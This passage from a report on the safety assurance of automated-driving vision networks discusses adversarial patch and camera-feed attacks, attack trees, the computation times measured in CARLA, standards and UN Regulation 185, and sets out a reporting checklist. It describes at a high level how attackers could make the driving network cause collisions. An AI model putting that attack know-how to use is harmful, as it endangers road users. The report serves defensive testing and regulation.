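| Window of opportunity | Any public road the car uses | Access to a particular car before or during the drive |
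| Equipment | A computer and a printer | A device in the camera connection and a fast computer |

The patch is more feasible on most of these factors. Its rating can change quickly, because once someone publishes a design, every later attacker needs much less time and expertise. Feasibility ratings should therefore include the date they were made.

Nicol and colleagues describe attack trees, diagrams that break an attack down into the steps it requires and the alternative ways of carrying them out. If the hours of work for each step are known, the attacker's easiest route is the one with the lowest total. Suppose the patch route takes 70 hours and the camera route 250. Protecting the camera connection until its route takes 1,000 hours does not help against an attacker who can choose, because the patch route still takes 70. A patch filter that adds 330 hours to the patch route, bringing it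 to 400, raises the attacker's minimum effort by only 180 hours, because the camera route then takes the least work, at 250 hours.

### Can an attacker compute the changes in time?

*Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA* (Huang, Ellis and Belguith, 2025) measured the harm from camera attacks and the time they take. It tested the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which changes all the pixels in a single step, and SimBA, which tries small changes and observes the model's response. The attacks raised collision rates from 12% to over 60% in urban scenarios and from 3% to over 95% on motorways. But even the most efficient attacks would have to run at least 60 times faster to meet the paper's 50-millisecond limit for real-time driving.

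A factor of 60 means that an altered image took at least three seconds to compute. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in that time, so the change would no longer fit the scene. Only a simulator can pause traffic while the attack runs. An attacker altering every frame from a 30-frame-per-second camera, one after another, would have 33 milliseconds per frame, so the attack would need to run 90 times faster.

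This is good evidence that the tested attacks, with that software and hardware, could not have worked frame by frame in a moving car, but weaker evidence about attacks in general. The Fast Gradient Sign Method needs only one gradient, which usually takes a few times as long to calculate as one run of the network. If the network runs in well under 50 milliseconds, most of the three seconds may come from inefficient software or a slow computer, and both can improve quickly.

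An attacker who prepares a patch or a universal pattern in advance doesn't need to compute anything during the drive, but adding the pattern to every frame still requires access to the camera feed. Piazzesi and colleagues note that others have demonstrated patches placed along the road. They also advise against ruling out attacks on a cabled camera feed, because hackers have already broken into vehicles remotely.

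Patches also limit the attacker to a small part of the image. In the DERAIL tests, GTRS-Aug's collision rate was far lower with the optimised patch than under the digital attack on the whole image, although the scenes differed. A claim about patches should use results from patch tests, because collision rates from the digital attack would overstate the danger and the 60-fold speed limit would understate it.

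### What the standards and regulations ask for

A driving network can misjudge a scene even when all its hardware works. *Enhancing Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems by Supporting Operation Simulation* (Su, Kang et al., 2023) therefore describes ISO 26262 as insufficient for automated driving and names ISO 21448 as a complement. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as low sun blinding a camera. Under it, developers identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, test the known ones, search for unknown ones and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Deliberate attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434.

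ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component, suitable training and test data, and a reasoned argument that the component meets the requirements. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, calls for a safety case for the whole autonomous product, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for its intended use. Neither document sets a perturbation budget or a required number of fault injections.

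The UN forum for vehicle regulations took a similar approach on 24 June 2026, when it adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties for manufacturers. They need an audited safety management system and credible test environments, including simulators. They must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human driver, and they must monitor its performance after it goes on sale.

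GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world tests and document the results in a safety case. The draft rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and later monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to a meeting report also published by GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer therefore can't get approval solely by showing a low collision count under attack. It also has to explain why the test is relevant and why its result can be trusted.

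Fault injection fits this framework fairly directly. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph that requires manufacturers to show that their scenarios cover normal, critical and failure situations. An amendment proposed in June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would also require them to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Manufacturers could use that documentation to state, for example, that the other cars in a simulator do not react to a crash.

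The rules exist in two legal forms. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries in a 1958 agreement will recognise one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this. China is drafting mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

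The version for the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early October 2026. UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month. However, the Secretary-General received the draft regulation on 28 July, and countries have six months to object to it, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026). An official of the UN working party told AFP that he expected the regulation to enter into force in January 2027. The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The consolidated version is dated 24 March 2026.

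The UN is still discussing specific rules for artificial intelligence. A Dutch proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs for a meeting in late October 2026, would regulate how companies develop and monitor AI, without product-specific AI tests or a new approval for each model update. If the UN adopted it, manufacturers would have to decide when an update makes old attack and fault results obsolete. Retraining can change which weights and pixels matter most, so a safety claim about one version does not automatically apply to the next.

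### What to report

The following list covers what a reader needs in order to check a claim or repeat the test:

| Item | Random faults | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Driving software, network weights, number format and simulator | Driving software, network weights, active defences and simulator |
| Fault or threat model | Which faults occur, where, when, for how long and how often | The attacker's goal, access, knowledge, budget, placement and timing, with the date of any feasibility rating |
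| Ranges | Lowest and highest values injected, and how the tester drew values between them | Lowest and highest value of each attacker limit |
| Search effort | Number of faults injected and number activated | Iterations, restarts, working hours and the effect of doubling the search |
| Baseline | Golden runs with the injection software installed but switched off | The same golden runs, plus random noise of equal size |
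| Repeats | Number of scenes, and number of runs per scene | Number of scenes, and number of new runs of the worst cases |
| Interval | Uncertainty in the failure share and in the fault rate | Uncertainty in the increase over the golden runs |
| Reversal | The fault rate or mix of faults that would change the verdict | The budget, duration, timing or road condition that would change the verdict |

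A complete claim about an attack, with invented figures, could read as follows:

> Version 4.2 of the driving software, tested in version 1.8 of the simulator, meets the requirement that printed patches of up to 0.25 m² on a parked car add no more than 5 collisions per 100 approaches. The assumed attacker knows the whole network and prepares a patch for each approach, but cannot change it during the drive. The test used patches from 0.05 to 0.5 m² and 300 randomly drawn approaches at 30–50 km/h in daylight on dry roads. The search for patches ran 400 iterations from each of five starting points. Doubling the iterations at 0.25 m² produced no further collisions, but a different search might find more damaging patches. The car collided in 6 golden runs, which had no attack, and in 10 runs with 0.25 m² patches. Six approaches became unsafe and two became safe, a net increase of 1.3 collisions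 per 100 approaches (95% interval −0.5 to 3.2). A second set of golden runs also produced 6 collisions. The increase exceeded the limit with 0.5 m² patches, which added 7.0 collisions per 100 approaches (3.8 to 10.2). It also exceeded the limit on wet roads, where 0.25 m² patches added 9.0 (5.4 to 12.6) in another 300 approaches.
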